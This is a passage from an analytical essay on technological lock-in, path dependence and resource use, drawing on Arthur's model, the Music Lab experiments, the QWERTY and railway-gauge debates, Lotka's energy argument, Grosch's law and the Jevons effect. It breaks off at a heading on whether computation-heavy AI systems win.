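Money can give a technology an early advantage if it comes in time. A little over 6 points would persuade the first adopter to take B, and a little over 3 would persuade the second. The third would be indifferent, and everyone from the fourth onwards would choose B without being paid, so slightly more than 9 points in total would capture the whole market. After a hundred people have taken A, persuading just the next person to take B would require more than 106 points. Companies understand this well, and Arthur noted that Netscape gave away its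 browser and won 70 per cent of the market.

### The Music Lab experiment

Real markets run only once, so nobody can check whether a different winner was possible. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of one market side by side. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Most of the 14,341 participants came through a website popular with teenagers.

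The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They randomly assigned a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as the measure of its quality.

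They did this twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The new layout strongly affected which songs people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50 per cent chance in the second.

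Seeing other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 as a single song takes all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment. In the second, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 in the independent group.

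Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, although all the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a third experiment, with 2,930 participants who were older and more international, social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable.

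Music Lab is only a partial test of Arthur's theory, because a high download count showed people what others liked but did not make a song sound better or cost less. The experiment is good evidence that such information can lead identical markets to different outcomes, but it does not establish that the differences would have lasted.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt (2019) argued that the worlds' rankings would probably have converged again. He divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In all eight worlds of the first experiment, and in seven of the eight in the second, the later half matched the independent group's ranking more closely than the earlier half.

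His criterion for lock-in on a worse option is that its share of new choices must be at least as large as its share of past ones. If 95 per cent of people have chosen it so far but only 55 per cent of newcomers do, its overall share falls, and later newcomers see a weaker signal. In Arthur's model, the leader always meets this criterion once it has passed its barrier, because every newcomer then chooses it.

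Van de Rijt tested the idea on 5,068 people, who made seven choices between pairs of things such as pictures, pieces of music and environmental proposals. He gave the less-liked option in each pair a false head start of about 93 per cent of the earlier choices. The better-liked option still recovered a majority in all seven cases. But when he showed people the options only as often as earlier participants had chosen them, many never saw the one with fewer earlier choices, and the less-liked option stayed ahead in two of the seven cases.

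In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts swapped the download counts of popular and unpopular songs in an experiment with 12,207 participants, and found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found that wherever the swap had favoured the worse song of a pair, the better one was gaining ground by the end. The two findings are compatible, since a false lead can attract real downloads and still shrink.

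Van de Rijt's argument is convincing for songs and opinions, where people lose little by going against the crowd. He accepts that it does not apply to technologies with increasing returns. Someone who prefers an unpopular telephone network, for example, still has fewer people to call.

### When Arthur's result weakens

Chance decides the outcome only when the two groups of adopters are close to equal in size. *Competing Technologies* treats them as equal, but *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, gives a formula for unequal groups. In the earlier example, with barriers at 10 and 30, A's chance of winning rises from 75 to 99.8 per cent if R-adopters make up 55 per cent of arrivals instead of half, and falls to 13 per cent if they make up only 45 per cent. So even a modest majority can make the winner fairly predictable in a market that locks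 in.

Weak feedback can also take too long to produce lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with 10,000 adopters and settings that put both barriers at a lead of 60. The average time to lock-in should then be 60 × 60 = 3,600 adoptions. When they halved the strength of the feedback, the barriers moved to 120 and the average time rose to 14,400 adoptions. With only 10,000 adopters, the market often ran out of people before lock-in.

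They next assumed that adopters cannot perceive a lead smaller than 5 per cent of the market, and follow their own taste when they see no difference. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten because, as under constant returns, a random lead shrinks as a share of the growing market. It typically falls below 5 per cent after about 400 adoptions. Much the same happened when people switched from their preferred technology only for a gain of at least 5 per cent. These assumptions seem reasonable for buyers who rarely see sales figures, but less so for software companies deciding which system to write for.

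However, Arthur found in the published version of his paper that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely.

The benefits of adoption also have to keep growing. If learning runs out and each technology's payoff levels off, the market gradually comes to resemble the case of constant returns, and both technologies can survive. The strength of the feedback therefore has to be measured in each market. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses a simple probability model to work out how much stronger the feedback must be for a firm that starts with a smaller share to reach a given degree of dominance.

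Lasting differences in what people need can also keep a market divided. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the industry until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle a wider range. Because manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton, some kept using mules.

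## How firmly a winning technology is locked in

A technology can hold almost a whole market for decades without being locked in. It may be better than its rivals, or its users may be waiting for their old machines to wear out. In either case, a better alternative will eventually displace it. A locked-in technology can survive even after the original machines have been scrapped and something better is on sale.

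### Path dependence, lock-in and inertia

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defined a process as path dependent if its own history changes the long-run odds of its possible outcomes. An urn of coloured balls, which he had used in 1985 to represent typists choosing keyboards, illustrates this. The urn starts with one red ball and one white. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, and red's expected long-run share rises from a half to two-thirds, whereas the thousandth draw barely changes the expected share.

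In this urn, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be any fraction between zero and one, so the colours can coexist indefinitely in proportions set by the early draws. One colour takes over only if the feedback is stronger, as in Arthur's model. Path dependence therefore does not imply that a single design wins.

Lock-in concerns how hard an outcome is to leave. David describes it as entering a region that a system can leave only if an outside force changes the system or people's incentives. A design can be locked in even if it would have won from any starting point, because it may be hard to remove once people have learned to use it.

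Ordinary inertia is weaker than lock-in. Suppose an old machine costs 6 per part to run, while a new type costs 4 to run and 3 to buy, or 7 in all. The factory sensibly keeps the old machine until it wears out. A replacement of the same type would then cost 6 + 3 = 9, so the factory buys the new type. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. On railways, however, wheels have to fit the track, and the two wear out at different times, so each replacement has to match whatever is still in use. This is why a gauge from the early nineteenth century is still in use, although none of the track or rolling stock from that time is.

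A technology that leads because it is far better can be hard to distinguish from one that is locked in, since a small price cut by a rival would win few customers in either case. To tell them apart, we have to ask what people would choose if they could all start afresh, with no machines installed and no skills learned. Even that comparison can be biased toward the leader, which may be better only because years of use have improved it.

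### The QWERTY dispute

David's 1985 article made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, would jam less often. Remington, an arms maker, took over production in 1873. The layout had no great lead at first. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

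Touch typing changed that, and David gave three reasons. A keyboard had to match the layout typists had memorised. Each layout became cheaper to use as more typists and machines shared it. And typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change one cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted. David concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early and "on the wrong system". As evidence that it was wrong, he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments of the 1940s, retraining typists on it had supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

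The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and reported finding almost nothing to support the view that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter version for the magazine *Reason*, recounts how they searched the main American libraries for the Navy study and finally got a copy from a Dvorak society in Vermont.

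The Navy's study was weak. Fourteen typists spent 83 hours on Dvorak machines and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This counted some of the QWERTY group's early improvement as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut that group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent and had apparently run the experiment himself.

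They preferred a 1956 test that Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists training four hours a day took well over 25 days to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay. The test was small, however, and Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* discusses this charge.

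Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition. In 1889 a typist named Thomas Osborne averaged 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. This refutes the popular story that a single typing contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard, but David had not relied on that story. As Puffert points out, David's explanation was that typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over.

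Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, noted that Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which Dvorak was 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster, but treat this as no clear advantage. Products normally gain customers from advantages of that size, so if Dvorak did not, something probably stood in its way. Kay also found that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873, and the layout stayed in use even though that problem soon disappeared.

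David thought the quarrel over which keyboard is best today missed his point. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) wrote that a historian establishes path dependence by showing that more than one lasting outcome was possible, and that the choice between them came about without anyone giving much weight to the consequences that interest us now. Proving that the market failed takes further evidence. He also wanted the sceptics to carry the burden of proof, since economic theory gives no general reason to expect the best technology to win where network effects are strong. That argument is only half convincing, because the lack of a guarantee that the best technology will win isn't evidence that a worse one did.

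The claim that QWERTY prevailed because of historical events has mostly held up, but the claim that it causes a huge loss has not. Even if another layout were 5 per cent faster, most people would not switch. If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of faster typing to make up that time, which is a year's work for a full-time typist and more than five years for somebody who types for an hour a day.

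### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, published five years after their keyboard article. They illustrated the degrees with home video recorders, where JVC's VHS format beat Sony's Betamax.

- First degree: the formats were equally good and an arbitrary early choice decided between them, so nobody lost anything.
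- Second degree: Betamax turned out to be better, but nobody could have known it while VHS was taking over. People may regret the result, though they made no mistake given what they knew.
- Third degree: people knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, and there was a workable way to get it at a cost below the benefit, yet the market still settled on VHS.

(These are imagined versions. Liebowitz and Margolis think that VHS suited most buyers better.)

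They count only the third degree as a market failure, because only there did people pass up an improvement they could have made. They expect it to be rare, since someone can profit by preventing an avoidable loss. In the earlier example, an owner of technology B who knew the payoffs could pay slightly more than 9 points to win the whole market and recover that sum from later customers.

The argument is sound, but only if a firm owns B, the better design. The market avoids the worse design by giving that firm control of the better one, and users then pay whatever the firm can charge. Keeping the market from settling on a worse design can therefore concentrate ownership.

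David objected that almost no cases can fit the third degree by definition, because if everybody would gain from a move even after paying all the costs of organising it, sensible people would already have moved. He added that those costs often result from the earlier choice, and that somebody might once have avoided them cheaply. David also uses "lock-in" for any state that people cannot leave without an outside push, whether it is good or bad, while Liebowitz and Margolis use it for one that everybody would profit from leaving.

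Their classification helps a government decide whether to intervene. It matters less for whether competition can lock in a design without anyone intending it, because an early lead can do that in all three degrees.

Britain's small coal wagons come closest to an avoidable error. They stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries owned many of the small wagons, and the law made the railways carry them or pay high compensation. The savings would also have come only after most of the old wagons had been replaced, so no company stood to gain much by switching first. The historian Va Nee Van Vleck defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Whether this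 counts as third degree depends on what it would have cost to change the law, which Scott did not work out.

### Experiments, railways and cars

Readers may suspect that single stories like these were picked to fit. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in the laboratory how likely people in a market are to stay with an inferior product over time, and found no case in which they did. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the problem exists mainly "in the minds of theorists" and seldom in actual markets.

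The result counts against the idea that network effects alone will lock people in. It applies less to typists or railways, because people in a laboratory session have not spent years learning one product or bought equipment that works only with that product. David's explanation of lock-in depends on those investments as well as the network effect.

Railway gauges provide better evidence about real investments, because many regions began building separately. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. That line opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. From the late 1830s many engineers favoured broader gauges, which left room for more powerful locomotives, and by the 1860s others favoured narrow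 ones, which could follow sharper curves. A region's gauge therefore depended a good deal on when it started building and which engineers it hired.

After that, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Regions that later settled on a single gauge always settled on one of the earliest. This is a little like the parallel worlds in Music Lab, except that engineers chose the starting points instead of assigning them at random. The pattern is hard to explain by merit, since many railway engineers today consider the standard gauge narrower than ideal.

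The variety of railway gauges caused most of the waste, and the choice of a poor gauge caused much less. Australia and Argentina still have three regional standards each, and passengers and freight still face a change of gauge at the border between France and Spain. Puffert attributes the variety to the builders' inability to foresee long-distance traffic, which would make it second-degree path dependence.

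Cars are harder to judge because the contest between electricity and petrol happened only once. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that nobody can refute the claim that electric cars would have been better if makers had stuck with them, since nobody knows what decades of extra battery research would have found. In 2021, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen asked the narrower question of whether an earlier electricity supply would have changed which cars manufacturers chose to make. They used data on early American car models to estimate how the spread of electricity affected the choice between electric and petrol cars. They concluded that most manufacturers would probably have chosen electric cars if electricity had spread 15 or 20 years sooner.

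That estimate assumes that manufacturers would have responded to electricity in the imagined history as they did in the real one. The slow growth of the electricity network is also a large, visible cause rather than a tiny accident, and it mattered because the network came after the car.

### What ends a lock-in

A converter or adapter lets people use one design with equipment or skills meant for another. It can weaken the leading design or strengthen it. Typewriter makers with other layouts could change their keys cheaply, so they switched to QWERTY to give their customers access to trained typists. The Apple IIc computer later had a built-in switch from QWERTY to Dvorak, and today almost any computer can make the change in software, but few people have done so. The remaining obstacle is the effort of relearning, for a gain that may be small, rather than incompatible machines.

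A large enough gain in quality can overcome an early lead. Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years, but its first tapes lasted only an hour. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours and cost $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut their price to $996. VHS was ahead within months, and by the middle of 1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

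Liebowitz and Margolis take VHS's win over Betamax as proof that buyers can abandon a worse technology. Puffert describes research suggesting that manufacturers and shops also backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Both accounts can be true, since longer tapes gave VHS its start and the feedback that had protected Betamax then worked against it.

VHS also benefited from a young market, in which most of the people who would eventually buy a recorder did not yet own one. If the number of users doubles every year and all the new ones choose the challenger, the challenger has half the market after one year and three-quarters after two, without any existing user switching. If the number of users grows by 5 per cent a year instead, reaching half takes more than 14 years. A lead is therefore less secure in a fast-growing market, provided that newcomers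 are willing to join the smaller group.

When each user would switch only if the others did, a collective decision may be the only way to change technologies. North American railways agreed on a common gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly through mergers and partly through cooperation between independent companies. Britain replaced its coal wagons only after the state had taken over both the railways and the mines. Even when one body can decide for everyone, though, the change may cost too much. Spain has kept its different gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion, although the gauge has become more of a nuisance as trade with the rest of Europe has grown.

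### Frugal designs and designs without owners

The same feedback can hold either a frugal or a wasteful technology in place. Farmers can control pests with chemicals, or they can rely partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifts between fields and kills the helpful insects, so it is hard for one farmer to give up chemicals while the neighbours keep spraying. The helpful insects also spread between fields, which gives farmers a reason to keep relying on them where the neighbours already do. The economists Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby found that either method can become locked in locally until a disruption, such as a new pest or resistance to a pesticide, dislodges it.

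The standard railway gauge has likewise lasted nearly two centuries while many engineers would have preferred something bigger. (A small design is not always a frugal one, as the coal wagons show.)

A locked-in standard doesn't need an owner either, as the keyboard and the railway gauge show. VHS did have an owner, JVC, but it beat Betamax partly because JVC shared it with several competitors, so more companies could make it, while Sony went ahead with Betamax without any major partner.

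Lock-in could therefore keep users on an AI system that needs a lot of computation even after electricity became expensive, as long as switching cost them more than the higher bills. It could equally keep users on a system that needs little computation after electricity became cheap.

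## Whether competition favours greater use of resources

Since lock-in favours neither heavy nor light users of resources, technologies will drift steadily towards heavier use only if the heavier variants win more often than they lose. The oldest general argument that they do comes from biology.

### Lotka's argument from energy

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka built on the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy. Lotka argued that organisms that are good at capturing energy and using it to survive leave more descendants. At first they only divert energy that others would have used. But if some energy is unused, a species that can tap it spreads without taking anything from its rivals, and the total flow of energy through living things rises.

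Faster turnover has the same effect. Lotka reasoned that if American farmers could double the growth rate of their crops and harvest twice a year, twice as much energy would flow through the same average mass of plants, which would then feed twice the population.

He held that selection raises the flow only while there remains "an unutilized residue of matter and available energy", a condition that people who cite him often omit. Where the supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses what it captures most economically.

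Suppose a hungry species captures 10 units of energy per individual and needs 5 to produce a descendant, while a thrifty species captures 6 and needs 4. When energy is plentiful, a hungry individual leaves 10/5 = 2 descendants and a thrifty one leaves 6/4 = 1.5, so the hungry species becomes a larger share of the population. If a drought leaves only 4 units for each individual, the hungry one leaves 0.8 descendants and the thrifty one leaves 1. To maintain its share during the drought, the hungry species would have to capture a quarter more energy per individual than the thrifty species.

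Lotka also cautioned that selection works only on the types that arise, so it was "not lawful to infer immediately" that evolution maximises the flow of energy. He still thought it probable, because among so many possible organisms, ones that capture more energy would appear sooner or later. Bettencourt goes further in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a modern introduction to the article, and argues that the idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That seems too strong, because although physics guarantees that organisms need energy, whether capturing more is worth the effort depends on what is left to capture.

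The ecologist Howard Odum turned Lotka's argument into a general rule about ecosystems, the maximum power principle. In 1955 he and R. C. Pinkerton argued that natural systems tend to run at the efficiency that gives the most useful work per unit of time, which is usually well below the highest efficiency they could reach. For example, suppose a machine uses 100 units of energy an hour at top speed and wastes a larger share of it the faster it runs. At a quarter of top speed it uses 25 units and turns 75 per cent of them into work, or about 19. At half speed it uses 50 and converts half, which gives 25. At three-quarters speed it uses 75 but converts only a quarter, which gives about 19 again. If selection favours work per hour, half speed beats both the slower, more efficient setting and the faster, more wasteful one.

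The weak point is the claim that selection rewards work per hour. Lewontin's conditions suit trees well enough but fit a forest badly, because a forest that captures more sunlight doesn't leave daughter forests. Critics have also complained that many ecologists adopted Odum's ideas without noticing basic problems in the physics. *Toward a more holistic ecology, and science*, a tribute to Odum, concedes that he may not have carried over all the refinements of thermodynamics, but questions whether ecology needs them. Lotka himself meant something narrower. Sciubba (2011) points out in *What did Lotka really say?* that Lotka was writing about available energy, the part that can do work, and that his principle matches later principles about entropy only under stringent extra conditions.

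For technology, the unused residue would be spare generating capacity, idle factories or uninvested money. While these last, a variant that turns more of them into something buyers want can outgrow a rival that uses less. Once they run short, the rival has the better chance. Under Lotka's argument, competition can therefore favour either greater or lesser use of resources, and a machine gains no advantage simply by using more electricity.

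### Driven and passive trends

Average resource use can also rise when heavy users have no advantage. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this point about the history of life. The first organisms were about as small and simple as an organism can be, so their descendants had room to spread only towards greater size and complexity. The largest species got larger and the average rose, even if any given lineage was as likely to shrink as to grow.

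Biologists call such a rise passive. In a driven trend, by contrast, most lineages have a bias towards higher values wherever they start.

Suppose a technology begins with one variant that uses 1 unit of computation, the least that will work. In each round, two successors replace each variant. In the undirected version, one successor uses one unit more than its parent and the other uses one unit less, or stays at 1 if its parent is already there. In the driven version, the successors use one and two units more than their parent. After three rounds, each version has eight variants.

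| | Undirected | Driven |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 |
| Average | 2 | 5.5 |
| Lowest | 1 | 4 |
| Highest | 4 | 7 |

In the undirected version, the average has doubled and the highest value has quadrupled, though nothing favoured the heavy users. A graph of only the record-holders would look like continual growth in both versions.

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea set out ways to tell an undirected trend from a driven one, the easiest of which is to look at the minimum. It stays at 1 in the undirected version and climbs to 4 in the driven one, because a real bias raises the small variants too.

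A more powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants, provided the ancestors are well chosen. In the last undirected round, the parents use 1, 1, 2 and 3 units. Four of their eight successors use more than their parents and only two use less. This apparent bias comes entirely from the two parents at the lower limit of 1 unit, whose successors could not use less. The parents at 2 and 3 units have two successors that use more and two that use less. *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview of the subject, therefore recommends starting from ancestors of intermediate size.

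McShea's remaining test uses a sub-group far from the limit. A family that starts at 10 units still averages 10 after three undirected rounds, but averages 14.5 after three driven ones. Fossils often come from only a single moment, so palaeontologists compare the shapes of size distributions instead of tracking averages over time. If the whole group has a long tail of large species, a driven trend should usually give the sub-group a similar tail, while an undirected one should not.

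Horses were once the standard example of steady growth in body size, but for their first 35 million years they stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and others became smaller. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, nobody would have thought of horses as an example of growth.

The tests have limits. A trend can be driven at one scale and passive at another. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with a group whose overall minimum rises although no lineage in it has a rising minimum. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) gives a method for dividing a trend into driven and passive portions, and applies it to the size of fossil rodents. Showing that a trend is wholly driven still doesn't identify its cause, and neither does the covariance in the Price equation.

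### Grosch's law and the mainframe

For about two decades, computing seemed to have the bias towards size that the claim requires. In 1953 Herbert Grosch proposed what he called Grosch's law. Under the law, as reproduced in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), making a calculation ten times cheaper takes a machine a hundred times faster.

A computer's power P rises with the square of its cost C, so P = kC², where k is a constant for machines of the same date. The cost of each calculation is then C/P = 1/(kC), which falls as the machine gets bigger. Spending twice as much on one computer buys four times the power, while buying two of the original computers only doubles it. Buyers with enough work to fill the bigger machine therefore save money by buying it, and those with less work save by sharing one.

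King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, found that until the late 1970s writers agreed almost unanimously that centralising computing saved money. The finance department usually owned the first computer, because payroll and accounting were the easiest jobs to program. Other departments had to queue for it and follow the finance department's rules. Many firms later moved the machine into a separate data-processing department under top management, which kept the savings but took the computer still further from most of its users.

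Kenneth Knight made the main attempt to check Grosch's law. In the 1960s he collected performance and rental costs for 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. For the machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, he found that performance rose as cost to the power of 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work, very close to Grosch's 2. His method may have contributed to this match. According to Musgrave (1973), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers*, Knight dropped machines that cost much more than his equation predicted because he considered them overpriced. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted his published data and got 2.38 for commercial work but 3.56 for scientific work, a gap that its author could not explain. For 63 machines introduced between 1963 and 1967, both analyses gave exponents between about 2.5 and 3.1, so the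 advantage of size was, if anything, larger than Grosch's law predicted.

A smaller 1966 study by Martin Solomon compared five models in IBM's System/360 range. Doubling the speed raised the monthly rent by about 40 per cent for multiplying matrices and by about 60 per cent for scanning fields of data. Under constant returns the rent would have doubled too, so the bigger machines were better value for both tasks.

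These studies all use prices, though, and IBM set those prices. Grosch wrote in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that the law had fitted well for decades, and "not entirely" because the industry made it come true by using it to set prices. Pricing could still have been much of the reason. Paul Strassmann, who had run computing for large organisations, later said it was never clear whether the law described IBM's costs or its price list, and that IBM's sales force used it to sell customers more computing than they needed. To the extent that the law reflected IBM's pricing and sales tactics, the preference for larger computers came from a seller's decision.

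By the 1980s the cost advantage of larger computers was hard to find. Phillip Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law still held among computers of similar size but not between size classes. A buyer might therefore gain by choosing the largest of the small computers but lose by moving up to a mainframe. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* extended the analysis and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the class between mainframes and desktop machines. Haim Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found constant returns, so that ten small machines cost about as much as one machine ten times as powerful. A reader objected in a letter, *Grosch's Law*, that Mendelson had assumed the constant returns he reported finding. But *Computer hardware performance*, which used both purchase and lease prices, also found no economies of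 scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985.

According to Shape of Code, the public data from after Knight's time are too sparse to settle the matter. But the studies all found that there was no longer one rule favouring size across all computers.

### Small machines and concentrated control

American buyers shifted from mainframes to smaller computers, according to 36 years of sales figures compiled in *Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing* (Peak and Azadmanesh, 1997). Mainframes, which cost roughly $500,000 to $2 million each, made up almost the whole market until 1964. Commercial minicomputers such as the PDP-8, which cost about $25,000, arrived in 1965. By about 1984 mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers had nearly equal shares, and after 1989 microcomputers were clearly ahead.

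The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, did most to bring down the price of computers. King records that by 1980 a complete small system with a disk drive and printer cost less than $6,000. A department could buy one out of its ordinary budget, sometimes without top management noticing. Departments therefore bought them partly for independence from the central computer department, as well as for cheaper calculation.

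Computer prices fail the minimum test for a driven rise, because the price of the cheapest computer on sale kept falling. The result would be different for calculations per machine, since later machines did far more work for each dollar.

Peak and Azadmanesh saw a cycle, and expected computing to swing back towards central machines in the late 1990s. Two cycles are weak evidence, especially since the sources they used for computer sales could differ by as much as 40 per cent. But computing did eventually swing back. Shape of Code notes that many users have returned to renting computer time through cloud services, and that large systems now gain from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many machines.

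The market for operating systems became concentrated even as computers became smaller. IBM chose Microsoft's MS-DOS for its first personal computers, and buyers and programmers adopted it too. Judge Jackson (1999), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, found that Microsoft had held more than 90 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers in every year of the previous decade. Its share stayed well above 80 per cent even with Apple's computers included.

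The processor market was nearly as concentrated. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* (FTC, 1998) used Intel's own market studies to put the company's share at about 80 per cent of world sales of general-purpose microprocessors, by value, in each of the previous five years. A later complaint, FTC (2009), put Intel's share of processors for personal computers and servers at 75 to 85 per cent of units since 1999. Customers wanted chips that ran the software they already owned. Performance doesn't explain Intel's share, since the 1998 complaint described the Alpha chips of a much smaller rival, Digital, as widely regarded as the fastest available.

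Cheap chips also required expensive factories. The FTC estimated that a new entrant would need more than $250 million to develop a high-performance processor and about $1.6 billion for a modern plant. Although computers had become smaller, most firms still could not afford the equipment to make the chips inside them.

Desktop computers that used fewer resources didn't always win either. In the 1990s a few firms sold "network computers", which relied on a distant server for storage and most of their processing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the Microsoft case give several reasons why few people wanted them. Ordinary personal computers had become so cheap that the saving was small, networks were slow and congested, and users would have depended on whoever owned the server.

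### Cheaper computing and more of it

When each use of a resource becomes cheaper, people may use it so much more often that total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Total consumption is the resource used per calculation multiplied by the number of calculations. If engineers halve the resource used per calculation, total consumption rises only if the number of calculations more than doubles. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price by its elasticity, e. If the price of a calculation also halves, the number of calculations grows by a factor of 2 to the power e. With an elasticity of 1.5, people do 2.8 times as many calculations and total consumption rises by 41 per cent, while with an elasticity of 0.5, they do 1.4 times as many and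 it falls by 29 per cent. The Jevons effect therefore depends on demand, and in some markets it won't happen.

Demand for computers seems fairly responsive to price. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007), by the computer designer Gordon Bell, calls it "fairly elastic" and gives unit sales for 2010 that range from tens of machines at around $100 million each to billions of devices, such as mobile phones, at under $100 each. Thirty machines at $100 million each would cost $3 billion, while two billion devices at $80 each would cost $160 billion.

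King described how this looked inside organisations. A university's financial administrators, unhappy with the campus computer centre, bought a minicomputer and hired ten people to run it. Three years later they had two minicomputers, a third on order and a staff of 40, and the computer centre they had left had grown as well. A maker of computer printers was debating whether to spend $300,000 on its data centre when it discovered that its departments had already spent over $1 million on small computers in twelve months. These are two stories from one author, but the sales figures point the same way. After inflation, American mainframe sales stayed flat from about 1976 to 1994 instead of falling, so the money for microcomputers came largely on top. (Without the small machines, mainframe sales might have gone on rising.)

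Whether computing came to use more resources depends on the measure. Suppose one mainframe costs $1 million, serves 200 people and does 100 units of computation a day. A thousand small computers then replace it, each costing $6,000, serving one person and doing 1 unit a day.

| Measure | One mainframe | A thousand small computers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per machine | $1,000,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost per daily unit of computation | $10,000 | $6,000 |
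| Cost per user | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

Computation has become 40 per cent cheaper, but each user costs 20 per cent more and the total cost is six times as high. Someone could honestly cite any of these figures in an argument about whether computing has become more or less demanding.

Buyers choose products by price and what they get for it, and nobody chooses total consumption. In this example the total rose because a less demanding machine reached people who had never had a computer to themselves and were in effect Lotka's unused residue. Total consumption can therefore rise for decades while the less demanding variant keeps winning, and the growth of computation in AI could in principle happen the same way. The load on a power grid depends on total consumption, however little each use requires. A firm hoping to enter the market must instead consider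 the cost of building a competitive product, which stayed enormous for processors while computers shrank.

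## Whether AI systems that use more computation win

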